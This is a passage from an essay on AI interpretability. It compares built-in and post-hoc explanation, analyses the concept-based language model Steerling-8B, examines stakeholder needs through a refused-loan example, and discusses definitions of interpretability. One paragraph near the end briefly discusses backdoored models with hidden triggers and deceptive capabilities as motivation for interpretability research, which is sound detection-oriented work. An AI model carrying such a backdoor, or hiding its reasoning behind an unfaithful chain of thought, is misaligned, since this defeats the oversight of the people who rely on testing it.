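*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a moderate version of interpretability by design in medicine. The strong version allows only simple models, which Grote thinks may not be feasible. Grote conditionally defends the moderate version, which combines deep learning with interpretable components. One example is a network by Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms using a form of case-based reasoning that radiologists use.

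Grote also considers reliabilism, the view that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if trials show they work, and reliabilists would judge a model by the same standard. Grote replies that a model's test results don't transfer to new settings as well as a drug's effects do. Different cameras, patients or labelling practices can make the model fail. For instance, many networks in one study detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy but relied on text markers or the position of patients' shoulders.

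This is a good reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that the model must be interpretable by design. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in a new hospital. Training on larger and more varied data might also make it work there, though medical data are scarce and privacy rules make them hard to share.

### When an approximate explanation is enough

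Mathematical results now support critics of post-hoc explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proofs also cover the search for concise circuits inside a network. They rule out general guarantees, but researchers may still find a good explanation of a particular model.

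Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but defends their use in science, distinguishing between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Critics such as Rudin ask how well an explanation matches the model, but a scientist ultimately wants to know whether it reveals something true about the phenomenon. In drug discovery, for example, feature attributions can pick out regions of a genome that may be responsible for producing a protein. If a laboratory experiment confirms this, the discovery is valid even if the attribution misdescribed the model.

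Oh relates the distinction between built-in and post-hoc interpretability to a philosophical debate about what justifies a belief. "Internalists" hold that people must be able to state their reasons for a belief, while "externalists" hold that a reliable process can justify it even if nobody can explain how the process works. Oh places built-in interpretability closer to internalism and post-hoc methods closer to externalism. On the externalist view, people can come to trust a post-hoc method by testing it, as they might a laboratory instrument.

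Oh's defence is compatible with Rudin's argument because it relies on experimental checks that courts don't have. A biologist who follows a false explanation wastes an experiment, but a judge can't run an experiment to find out that the reason given for a risk score is false. Oh's claim also covers only accessible models trained to make scientific predictions, not generative models. Madsen and colleagues similarly suggest using built-in interpretability for critical applications and post-hoc explanation where experiments can verify the result.

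### What does "post-hoc" mean?

These arguments assume that people can tell built-in methods from post-hoc ones. Søgaard, who audited ten taxonomies and found faults in all of them, considers this distinction "inherently problematic". A local method is post-hoc because it runs after the model has made a prediction, while a global method is post-hoc because it runs after training. A taxonomy that also sorts methods into local and global therefore uses "post-hoc" in two senses.

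Defining "post-hoc" as "after training" would remove this ambiguity, since a method that explains a trained model's prediction also runs after training. A more serious problem is that timing doesn't separate post-hoc from built-in interpretability. A bank clerk who traces an applicant's path through a decision tree does so after both training and prediction, yet the tree is generally considered to have built-in interpretability. Only the choice of a model with readable paths was made before training.

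Søgaard's second objection concerns probes, which researchers normally train on a finished network. They could instead train a probe together with the network during the last epoch, the final pass through the training data. Søgaard asks whether such a probe would be built-in or post-hoc, and sees a continuum that is hard to divide in two. TracIn is similarly hard to classify, because it uses several checkpoints from during training.

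A better question is whether training the probe changes the network. If developers use the probe's errors to update only the probe's own weights, the network turns out the same as it would have without the probe, which only measures it, however early the probe's training starts. If they also use those errors to update the network's weights, they are training the network to make the concept easy to detect. Even then, the network may not use the concept to produce its output.

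In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) call a method built-in if the explanation arises during the prediction and the model relies on it. They accept that such a model can still be "opaque to some extent". In a concept bottleneck model, for example, an opaque network may detect the concepts before a simple logistic regression turns them into an answer.

Madsen and colleagues give two more examples. A neural module network might answer a question by running the program find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is readable, but each of its three functions is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests. Attention weights in older language models show how much each intermediate representation contributes to the output. People often read them as showing how much each word contributes, but a recurrent network may already have mixed information from several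 words into one representation.

Calderon and Reichart classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, since researchers study a network that already exists. But its aim is transparency in Lipton's sense, which Lipton contrasts with post-hoc explanation. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reflect this aim in the title of their survey of research on the inner structures of deep networks, *Toward Transparent AI*. If researchers ever explained every part of a network this way, the network would be decomposable even though nobody had designed it to be.

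### Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, is a harder case. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it to route its predictions through concepts that people can read. Andreas Madsen is also the first author of the 2024 paper. The model has 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in masked words in 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

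An ordinary language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, for each position in the text. Its last layer turns h into a score for every token that could appear there. Steerling has a concept module just before the last layer, which splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for about 33,700 known concepts, each with a name and description. Similarly, u is a weighted sum of the directions for roughly three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and ε is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder.

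The equation would be exact for any language model and any list of concepts, however badly chosen, because the remainder ε is whatever k and u leave out. Guide Labs acknowledges that if the remainder carried most of the prediction, the decomposition would be exact but "practically vacuous". The training procedure is meant to prevent this by penalising the model for predicting the wrong known concepts, randomly blanking out part of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it, and replacing some predicted concepts with the correct ones for much of the run.

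Concepts account for about 88% of each prediction by the company's measure, but this includes the unnamed concepts, so a person can't read all of it. The measure also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, which can overstate the concepts' share. If known concepts add 50 to a score, unnamed ones subtract 48 and the remainder adds 2, the total is 4 and half of it comes from the remainder. The concepts' share would still be 98% by this measure.

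The names may also be a weak point, because a language model wrote them. Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without the name. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names above names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). This is fair evidence that many of the names make sense, but it doesn't show that each variable contains only what its name describes. A variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, a fault known as concept leakage.

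Steerling fails Lipton's test of simulatability because nobody can work through its 8 billion parameters. It would fail even if someone supplied all the concept activations. At most 160 concepts contribute at each position, so each token's score is the sum of up to 161 numbers. But the vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, so finding the one with the highest score could take about 16 million additions.

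The model is only partly decomposable. In the last step, the known concepts have an intuitive meaning, but the unnamed concepts and the remainder don't. The large network that computes h, and so determines which concepts are active, doesn't have one either. Guide Labs says that its kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

Steerling isn't algorithmically transparent either, because nobody has proved what its training converges to. Scores on a general-knowledge test began to fall about halfway through the main training run, and the known and unnamed concepts began to overlap in the final third. The developers traced the causes only after the run ended. They forecast the model's overall error more successfully, predicting 2.61 from smaller models when the actual figure was 2.72.

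Building concepts into the model did not automatically make them useful for controlling it. After the main training run, the developers tried to steer the model's writing by adding a concept's direction to its hidden states. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added, so the developers had to train the model specifically to respond to steering.

Steerling's other explanations are closer to post-hoc methods. Guide Labs uses integrated gradients to show which input words mattered, with the mask token as the baseline. Masks appeared throughout training, so the model has learned to treat them as missing information. But integrated gradients also uses points between the mask and the actual word, which didn't appear in training. The system traces an output to training data by retrieving similar passages, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that these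 caused the output.

### What Steerling says about the cost of interpretability

The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
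| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

The gap after instruction tuning is much wider, about 26% of the other models' average. Neither comparison isolates the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in compute, data and training method. Guide Labs ran a better test by comparing smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the loss doesn't grow with scale.

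This supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not ruin accuracy, even for language models, which Rudin's examples did not cover. But Steerling's developers also tried removing the remainder, the uninterpreted part of the model, so that every prediction would go entirely through concepts. Performance fell so much that they kept the remainder. Gao and colleagues describe this compromise in earlier models with similar side channels, which they say "blur this line" between built-in and post-hoc interpretability. They still class such models as built-in, and say that the models give up some fidelity for capability.

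### Timing, guarantee or degree?

Madsen and colleagues (2024) argue that neither built-in nor post-hoc interpretability has produced many successes. Built-in methods often keep black-box parts, and post-hoc attributions often contradict one another. They propose three alternatives: designing models so that the faithfulness of explanations is easy to measure, optimising models so that explanations become faithful, and building models that produce an explanation with each prediction.

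Masking is an example of the first alternative. Researchers often test an attribution by deleting the words it marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes. An ordinary model may not have been trained on text with gaps, so its output may change merely because the input is unusual. If developers train the model on text with masked words, the test becomes fairer, and researchers can apply it to attributions from a post-hoc method.

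The 2026 paper, however, lists training with masks as an example of built-in interpretability. Its definition allows this because it is relative to a particular kind of explanation. The explanation must predict, within a stated error, what happens when someone changes the input or a concept, and it must account for a stated share of the output. A model can therefore have built-in interpretability for some questions but not others.

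Chains of thought are also hard to classify. Calderon and Reichart count them as built-in because the model writes them during the prediction. Guide Labs discusses them among post-hoc methods because ordinary training doesn't ensure that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer. Both describe the timing correctly, but they disagree about whether the model relies on what it writes.

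The most useful way to draw the line is therefore by guarantee. A method is built-in to the extent that the model's design ensures that an explanation of a given kind will be true. Timing usually goes along with this, since developers have to build in a guarantee before training ends, but an early start doesn't create one. The guarantees also differ greatly in how much they cover:

| Case | What the design guarantees |
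|---|---|
| Small decision tree | The path a person reads is the whole calculation |
| Network whose risk score must rise with each past offence | The direction of one feature's effect |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to a score, but not that its name is accurate or why it was active |
| Chain of thought | Nothing, unless training ties the text to the answer |
| Circuit analysis of an ordinary network | Nothing in advance, though experiments can later support the explanation |
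| LIME | Nothing about the model's reasons |

Rudin describes the first two rows as opposite ends of a "spectrum", from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. A weak guarantee may be less informative than good evidence gathered afterwards. A researcher who has tested a circuit thoroughly may understand more about an ordinary network than someone who knows only that a risk score rises with past offences. Rudin's preference for built-in interpretability is therefore most convincing when the guarantee covers the question a decision depends on. A defendant can see whether the three-rule model counted the current charge, but could not learn this about a network from a guarantee that covers only the effect of past offences.

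## Do the categories match what users need?

People who ask for an explanation usually have a question in mind, such as why a bank refused them a loan. The labels post-hoc, local and model-agnostic don't tell them whether a method can answer it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes even Lipton's three kinds of transparency as a "predominantly technical" view of a system. Sokol and Flach hold that an explanation succeeds only if it gives its recipient understanding, which depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. For example, a person can use a light switch knowing only that it turns on the light, but has to understand the circuit to repair the wiring.

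### Lipton's five aims

Lipton lists five aims behind the demand for interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. None of them corresponds to a single technical category.

Trust is the vaguest of these needs. If it means confidence that a model performs well, accurate results should be enough, and interpretability is unnecessary. Trust can also mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control should not add mistakes. Someone could check this by comparing the model's mistakes with people's, without an explanation of how the model works.

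People interested in causes hope a model will suggest hypotheses to test. Regression weights and neural network attributions can both do this, but neither can rule out an unobserved common cause. A model can be informative simply by showing a doctor similar past cases. Fairness may require a global check for discrimination, or a local explanation that one person can use to contest a decision. Lipton adds that such a local explanation must make claims that could be proved false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are.

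A model is transferable if it keeps working under new conditions, and an interpretable model may not be transferable. The US credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score stops predicting repayment. Understanding the model may even make it easier to game.

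In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that researchers invoke stakeholders without asking them what they want. The title is a reason an imagined researcher gives for building interpretable models. Some demands may be impossible to meet. For example, if borrowers insist that whoever judges their application must understand what a loan is, no explanation method can make a model trained on past loans acceptable to them. Other complaints are misdirected, since linear models are no better than neural networks at telling essential correlations from spurious ones. Lipton recommended inviting stakeholders into the discussion, but offered no data on what they want.

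### Sorting people instead of methods

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a system. For each role, they consider whether the person needs explanations of outputs or transparency. They use "transparency" to mean information about the system's workings and training data, which is closer to disclosure.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts these roles and uses David Marr's framework for cognitive science to assign each one a typical question. "What" questions are about which outputs the system computes from which inputs. "Why" questions are about which features of the world those outputs track. "How" questions are about the steps in between, and "where" questions are about the hardware that carries out those steps.

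| Role | In the case of a loan | Needs, according to Tomsett and colleagues | Main question, according to Zednik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The system's developers | Explanations and disclosure | How, where |
| Operator | The clerk who enters the data | Explanations, sometimes disclosure | What |
| Executor | The senior staff who decide | Explanations | Why |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Explanations, sometimes disclosure | Why |
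| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | Disclosure | Why |
| Examiner | The regulator | Explanations and disclosure | Why |

Zednik's questions help people choose a method. A heat map can answer a "why" question if the highlighted pixels form a recognisable feature. In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs, and a heat map would have highlighted the clouds.

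"How" questions need other tools, such as probes. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read sums like 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right and calculate the answer. After reading the 3, a network that solves the inner bracket first should hold the value −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6 (5 − 2 + 3). The probe results fit the running total better. A developer could use this result, but a borrower seems unlikely to ask for something similar.

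The match between roles and questions is less convincing for applicants. Zednik says that applicants ask "why" questions, and that "what" questions come mainly from operators. But an applicant might ask, "Would the bank have accepted me with less debt?" That is a question about the output for a different input, which seems to make it a "what" question by Zednik's definition.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people's interests, goals and demands, which they call desiderata. In their model, an explanation gives someone information, the information leads to understanding, and the understanding helps to satisfy a desideratum, but each step can fail. People may also have to settle for knowing whether a system has the property they want, since an explanation can show an applicant that a model is unfair without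 making it fair. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review written for the construction industry, quotes Langer and colleagues' point that stakeholders "want to know or be able to assess" whether a system satisfies a desideratum.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to deriving people's needs from their roles. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, for example, but they need different explanations. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they want:

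- Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the social setting.
- Needs have three levels. The long-term goals are understanding and trust. Below them are seven objectives, such as improving a model or contesting a decision, and five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

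One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination can help a loan applicant contest a refusal and help a loan officer decide how much to rely on the model.

The engineering association IEEE divides people differently in its transparency standard, P7001. According to the summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For end users, level 0 is no transparency, level 1 is general information, level 2 interactive information, level 3 answers to "why" questions, level 4 answers to "what if" questions, and level 5 continuous explanations adapted to the user. Developers have no group of their own, and it isn't obvious where a refused applicant belongs,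 because it is the bank's staff who use the system.

### One refused loan

An invented example shows how much people's needs can differ even when the model is very simple. A bank scores applicants by their income and debt, in thousands of dollars:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 (the last term only for residents of the Northside district)

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant from Northside earns $40,000 and owes $12,000, which gives a score of 6, so the bank refuses the loan.

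A feature attribution might compare this person with the average applicant, who earns $45,000 and owes $8,000. One applicant in five lives in Northside, so the deduction for living there averages 2 points across all applicants.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Debt | −24 | −16 | −8 |
| District | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| Total | 6 | 27 | −21 |

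The table correctly shows what counted against the applicant, but someone who plans to apply again needs to know what to change. From a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn that paying off $2,000 of debt would raise the score to 10. The attribution and the counterfactual are both local explanations, and the bank could produce both with post-hoc, model-agnostic methods. The three common dimensions therefore don't help the bank decide which one to give the applicant.

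The counterfactual also omits that an applicant from any other district with the same income and debt would have scored 16 and received the loan. Someone who wanted to challenge the refusal as discriminatory would need to know this, and the advice about paying off debt, though true, could distract them from it.

A regulator would want to know how the bank treats Northside as a whole. The formula shows that the bank refuses residents whose score before the deduction is at least 10 but below 20, though it would accept them if they lived elsewhere. The number of people affected depends on who applies, so the regulator also needs the bank's records.

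The developer already knows the formula but may want to know why training produced a 10-point deduction. Perhaps many Northside borrowers defaulted the year a local factory closed. The developer can't learn this from the finished model and has to examine the training data.

The applicant may still find an error before the developer does. If the $12,000 includes a loan the applicant has already repaid, they are the most likely to notice. Suresh and colleagues argue that debugging isn't only a developer's concern, and this example supports them. They would also consider an explanation of the Northside deduction incomplete if it omitted relevant social history, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

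### What do people ask about?

Researchers have since asked some people what they need, as Lipton called for. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) studied industry practice and distinguished between people who build models, people who test them ("breakers") and people who use them. Suresh and colleagues report that one interviewee in that study, the head of AI at a bank, had to justify automated credit decisions to customers. They also cite Tonekaboni and colleagues, who interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments. The clinicians wanted to know which medically relevant features a model had used, so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

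Some of the requests don't call for an explanation method. In a study by Cai and colleagues, doctors consistently asked about an AI tool's specific limitations. A table of error rates for different kinds of patient might help them more than any explanation of single predictions, but most taxonomies of explanation methods wouldn't include one. In interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, summarised by Winikoff and colleagues, people valued being able to talk to a system's developers and to practitioners they trusted.

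According to Suresh and colleagues, Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their models, but only the organisations' own developers used the explanation methods.

Calderon and Reichart looked at what researchers use. They retrieved over 14,000 papers, and a language model picked out about 2,000 on the interpretability of language-processing systems and labelled them. Its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. Researchers outside language processing rarely explained a model's internal components, and nearly half of their papers used explanations in ordinary language. This is only weak evidence that many people have little need for research on network internals, because people can only use what is available. Calderon and Reichart suspect that LIME and SHAP are popular among non-developers because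 their software is easy to use. The researchers who wrote these papers are also unlikely to have the same needs as patients or borrowers.

Other studies cover ordinary software, whether or not it contains AI. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste and colleagues (2024) surveyed 84 people and collected 315 needs for explanation. They sorted these into system behaviour, interaction, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and the user interface.

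*Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* uses a larger collection of 4,495 reviews, of which 2,185 expressed a total of 3,298 needs. The researchers chose reviews both with and without needs, so these figures don't show how common such needs are. The taxonomy labels each need on four dimensions: whether it concerns an update or future plans, whether the app behaved unexpectedly, whether it concerns a feature, and which part of the system or its surroundings it is about.

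For example, a user might ask, "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" LIME can't answer this because it explains a model's predictions, and removing the feature was the company's decision. Similarly, if a bank refuses loans because it has decided to lend less this year, even a perfect explanation of the risk score won't tell applicants why it refused them.

The researchers also checked whether different people would apply the labels the same way. Two raters used an early version on 104 reviews. They agreed on 75% of the individual labels, but on all four labels for only 35 reviews. Three other raters applied a refined version to a separate dataset. Their agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across the dimensions, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For "feature confusion", a common label, it was only 0.41. Because the reviews and raters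 were different, the two results can't show whether the refinement helped. The paper also leaves open whether sorting needs in this way leads to better software.

### Do people understand the inputs?

Most explanations of models that use tabular data refer to the input features, so they are of little use to someone who doesn't know what those features mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. Lipton's decomposability already requires each input to make sense individually, but Lipton gave no way to measure whether it does.

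Rossberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this purpose. They refined it with six experts, two small focus groups and an 89-person pilot study, then recruited 1,440 people online. Each person rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as cholesterol, debt and "recruitment strategy". They used half of the participants' answers to group the questionnaire's statements and the other half to check the grouping.

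The final scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. One group of statements covers whether people know what a feature means and how it is measured, and the other covers whether they consider it a sensible basis for the prediction. Developers could give the scale to a sample of their users and favor high-scoring features when training a model.

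The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, and nobody tested whether they were right. The second group of statements also mixes understanding with approval. One focus-group participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair, and mentioned postcodes in mortgage decisions. The researchers left the suggestion out because they decided that fairness had nothing to do with understanding, but the final scale includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." An applicant who understands that the bank deducts points for Northside, but objects to it, would therefore give the feature a lower score. A developer should look at the two groups of statements separately.

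### How well founded are the user-centred schemes?

Schemes that sort people can be as arbitrary as schemes that sort methods. Tomsett and colleagues arrived at their six roles by discussing scenarios and drawing on earlier papers, and they call the result "a first draft". They disagreed among themselves about who makes the decision when a doctor uses a diagnostic system, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient accepts or refuses it. Hoffman and colleagues found in interviews that people moved between the viewpoints of different roles, including roles that weren't theirs, so a developer can't assume that a person's job title determines their questions.

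Suresh and colleagues avoid sorting stakeholders into fixed roles, and they checked their scheme by using it to code 58 papers about interpretability. They found a gap in this literature. While 23 of the papers mentioned people with practical knowledge of machine learning tools, only 2 mentioned personal know-how, such as a researcher's intuition about a network. This shows that the scheme can describe what researchers write about stakeholders, but not whether it can describe the stakeholders themselves.

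Even an accurate record of what people ask for may not show what would help them. In Hase and Bansal's experiments, people's ratings of explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's coefficients could make people worse at correcting its errors. A loan officer may sincerely want to see the formula and still make worse decisions with it. In Langer and colleagues' terms, receiving the information would not have satisfied the officer's desideratum.

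People also can't ask for explanation methods they have never heard of. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that some researchers expect data scientists to have trouble discussing these methods directly with stakeholders, and recommend asking stakeholders what they want to achieve instead. For example, an applicant may never have heard of counterfactual explanations but can say that they want to be accepted next time.

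### From a need to a method

A developer who knows what people need still has to choose a method, and most of these schemes offer little help. Tomsett and colleagues only say whether a role calls for explanations, disclosure or both. Suresh and colleagues deliberately leave methods out of their hierarchy, because the right method depends on the person's knowledge, objective and circumstances. Zednik connects methods to questions, but lists heat maps under both "what" and "why".

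*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* tries to address this gap with a decision tree that accompanies AI Explainability 360, an open-source IBM toolkit with eight explanation methods. Its first questions are whether someone wants a fixed or an interactive explanation, whether it should explain the data or the model, and whether it should be local or global. Later questions separate built-in from post-hoc methods, and explanations based on features from those based on examples. Some branches end in a question mark because the toolkit has no method for them.

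The paper follows three people at a bank through the tree:

- A loan officer wants to check a recommendation to approve one applicant, and reaches a method that finds similar people in the data.
- A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and reaches a method that identifies which features keep the decision as it is and which would have to be different.
- An executive wants to know whether the model's reasoning is sound overall, and reaches a global surrogate.

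The tree is less helpful once the applicant reaches the branch for features, which contains LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In the Northside example, an attribution and a counterfactual answered different questions, and only the counterfactual showed the applicant how much debt to pay off. The toolkit in the paper's scenario had only one suitable method on this branch, so there was nothing to choose between. A developer with access to all the published methods would have to choose among them without the tree's help.

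The evidence for the tree is also thin. The paper describes the scenario as if the three people were using the tree themselves, but notes that a data scientist would more often choose for them. The scenario shows that someone who already knows the methods can trace a sensible path to each one, but not that a data scientist would choose better with the tree than without it, or that the applicant would understand the result.

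Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet has a different purpose. It is meant for specifying what explanations a system must provide or for comparing systems. It records how reliable the explanations are and why, whether users can find out how the system works and how well, and which questions it can answer. The questions include "why not?", "what if?", "how to be?" (what would have to change to get a certain outcome) and "how to still be?" (what could change without affecting it). The questions are partly drawn from a study by Liao and colleagues, who interviewed 20 designers at IBM.

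This list separates needs that the decision tree groups together. A refused applicant who wants to reapply is asking "how to be?", and a bank could require a system to be able to answer that question before buying it. The paper includes completed scoresheets for a range of applications, which is evidence that the scoresheet works for different kinds of system, but it doesn't report that anyone chose a better system because of the scoresheet.

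Technical categories remain useful at a later stage. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) is about meeting both stakeholders' needs and the requirements of the EU's AI Act, yet it uses Speith's taxonomy to select explanations for a clinical decision-support system. A developer has to know what a method requires as well as which questions it can answer. If the bank had bought its model from a supplier that kept the formula secret, it could not use integrated gradients, however well they suited the applicant's question. It could still use LIME or a model-agnostic search for counterfactuals, and would choose between them based on that question.

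## Can interpretability be given one definition, and does it need one?

Interpretability may not need a definition. A developer who knows that a refused applicant wants to reapply, for example, can choose a counterfactual explanation without first defining the term. Some researchers think the concept is of little use, and some would rather judge interpretability research by what people can do with it. Others have kept looking for a definition, and since 2025 one group has proposed several mathematical ones.

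### Krishnan's case against the concept

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes the common view that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Krishnan first argues that "interpretability" and its near-synonyms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so they are poor tools for solving the problems that made people want interpretability. A formal definition can't easily fix this, because without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few weights, captures it.

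Krishnan then argues that people often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. Researchers who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, and so overlook other solutions. Krishnan advises discussing the aims directly wherever possible.

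The bank that deducts points from Northside residents illustrates this advice well. A regulator who suspects discrimination can test for it without the formula or an explanation method, by changing only the district on each application and running the model again. Some of the refused applicants would now get a loan, which proves that living in Northside counted against them.

But Krishnan's advice helps only where the aim is clearer than "interpretability" is, and aims can be vague too. Suppose the bank replaced the district with the branch where people applied. Changing the district would then have no effect, and the regulator would have to decide whether using the branch also counts as discrimination.

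Erasmus and colleagues reply directly to Krishnan and want to supply the missing definition. Grote's work on medical AI suggests another answer. Grote discusses opacity in terms of aims, much as Krishnan recommends, so that opacity matters only to the extent that it stops a model from working in new settings or stops clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Grote compares three ways to achieve these aims and still finds interpretability by design the most promising. Stating the aims first therefore doesn't make interpretability redundant, because it may be the best way to achieve them.

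### Problems without a direct test

Krishnan claims only that many problems have solutions other than interpretability, and the argument is weakest where nobody can test for the problem directly. Someone who suspects that a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk can add asthma to a patient's record and compare the scores. Thinking to test asthma is harder, and reading the model is one way to find faults that nobody has thought of.

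Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case in which the output contains no visible error. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, so the masculine form is a valid translation. The model may have chosen it as the linguistic default, or because it associates doctors with men. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that without a reliable interpretation of the model's workings, people can measure such a bias only across a whole test set, if at all.

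This example is less of a problem for Krishnan than it first appears, because a tester can replace "doctor" with "nurse" and a dozen other jobs and see whether the gender changes. But the tester must already suspect a gender bias. Lee and colleagues also imagine a case where nobody has ever thought of gender bias, and suggest that researchers might discover it by finding that the model's internal representations of gender and profession are entangled.

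A backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, is harder still to find by testing. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) doubt that black-box testing alone can rule out backdoors or deceptive capabilities. They also concede that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. Such cases show why someone might need interpretability, but they don't show that any current method meets that need.

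### A definition based on prediction

Krishnan's doubts about formal definitions have company. Murphy's 2023 textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* holds that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, quote this sentence and then propose a mathematical definition, which they call inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of making predictions, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

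τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

In other words, translating the model's prediction (left) must always give the same answer as translating the input and having the user make the prediction (right).

One example is a model with two inputs and one output, each an unlabelled zero or one. In the translation, X₁ means "is the digit one", X₂ means "is red" and the output means "is even". The only digits are zero and one.

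| Object | X₁, X₂ | Model's output | Input in the user's terms | User's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0, 1 | 1 | Not a one, red | Even |
| Black zero | 0, 0 | 1 | Not a one, not red | Even |
| Black one | 1, 0 | 0 | A one, not red | Not even |

The routes agree in every row, so the model is interpretable to anyone who knows which digits are even. Translating "one" as "unum" for a Latin speaker would work just as well. But translating both values of X₁ as "a one" would fail, because the user would then call the zeros odd.

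Under this definition, every function is in principle interpretable to some possible user, though perhaps not to any existing one. Interpretability is also a matter of degree, because the routes may agree on some inputs but not others.

Checking the definition directly is rarely possible. Agreement on the training examples doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones, so a complete check has to cover every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* mistakenly states that there are more of these pictures than atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated to have about 10⁸⁰. The claim would be true of pictures of 17 by 17 pixels.

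The proposed solution is to check concepts instead of pixels. If the model first reduces each picture to ten yes-or-no concepts, and its output depends on nothing else, the table has only 1,024 rows. The paper proves that this kind of shortcut works if the concepts preserve the information relevant to the task and the translation is sound, meaning that the model's "red" and the user's "red" apply to the same objects. Much of the original difficulty remains, because someone would still have to go through all the pictures to be certain that the model recognises "red" wherever a person would.

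The definition captures only part of what Lipton meant by simulatability. The equation does not limit how long the user may take or require h to resemble the model's own calculation. The mortgage broker who predicts a bank's decisions from experience would satisfy the definition, at least for familiar kinds of applicant.

### Four symmetries

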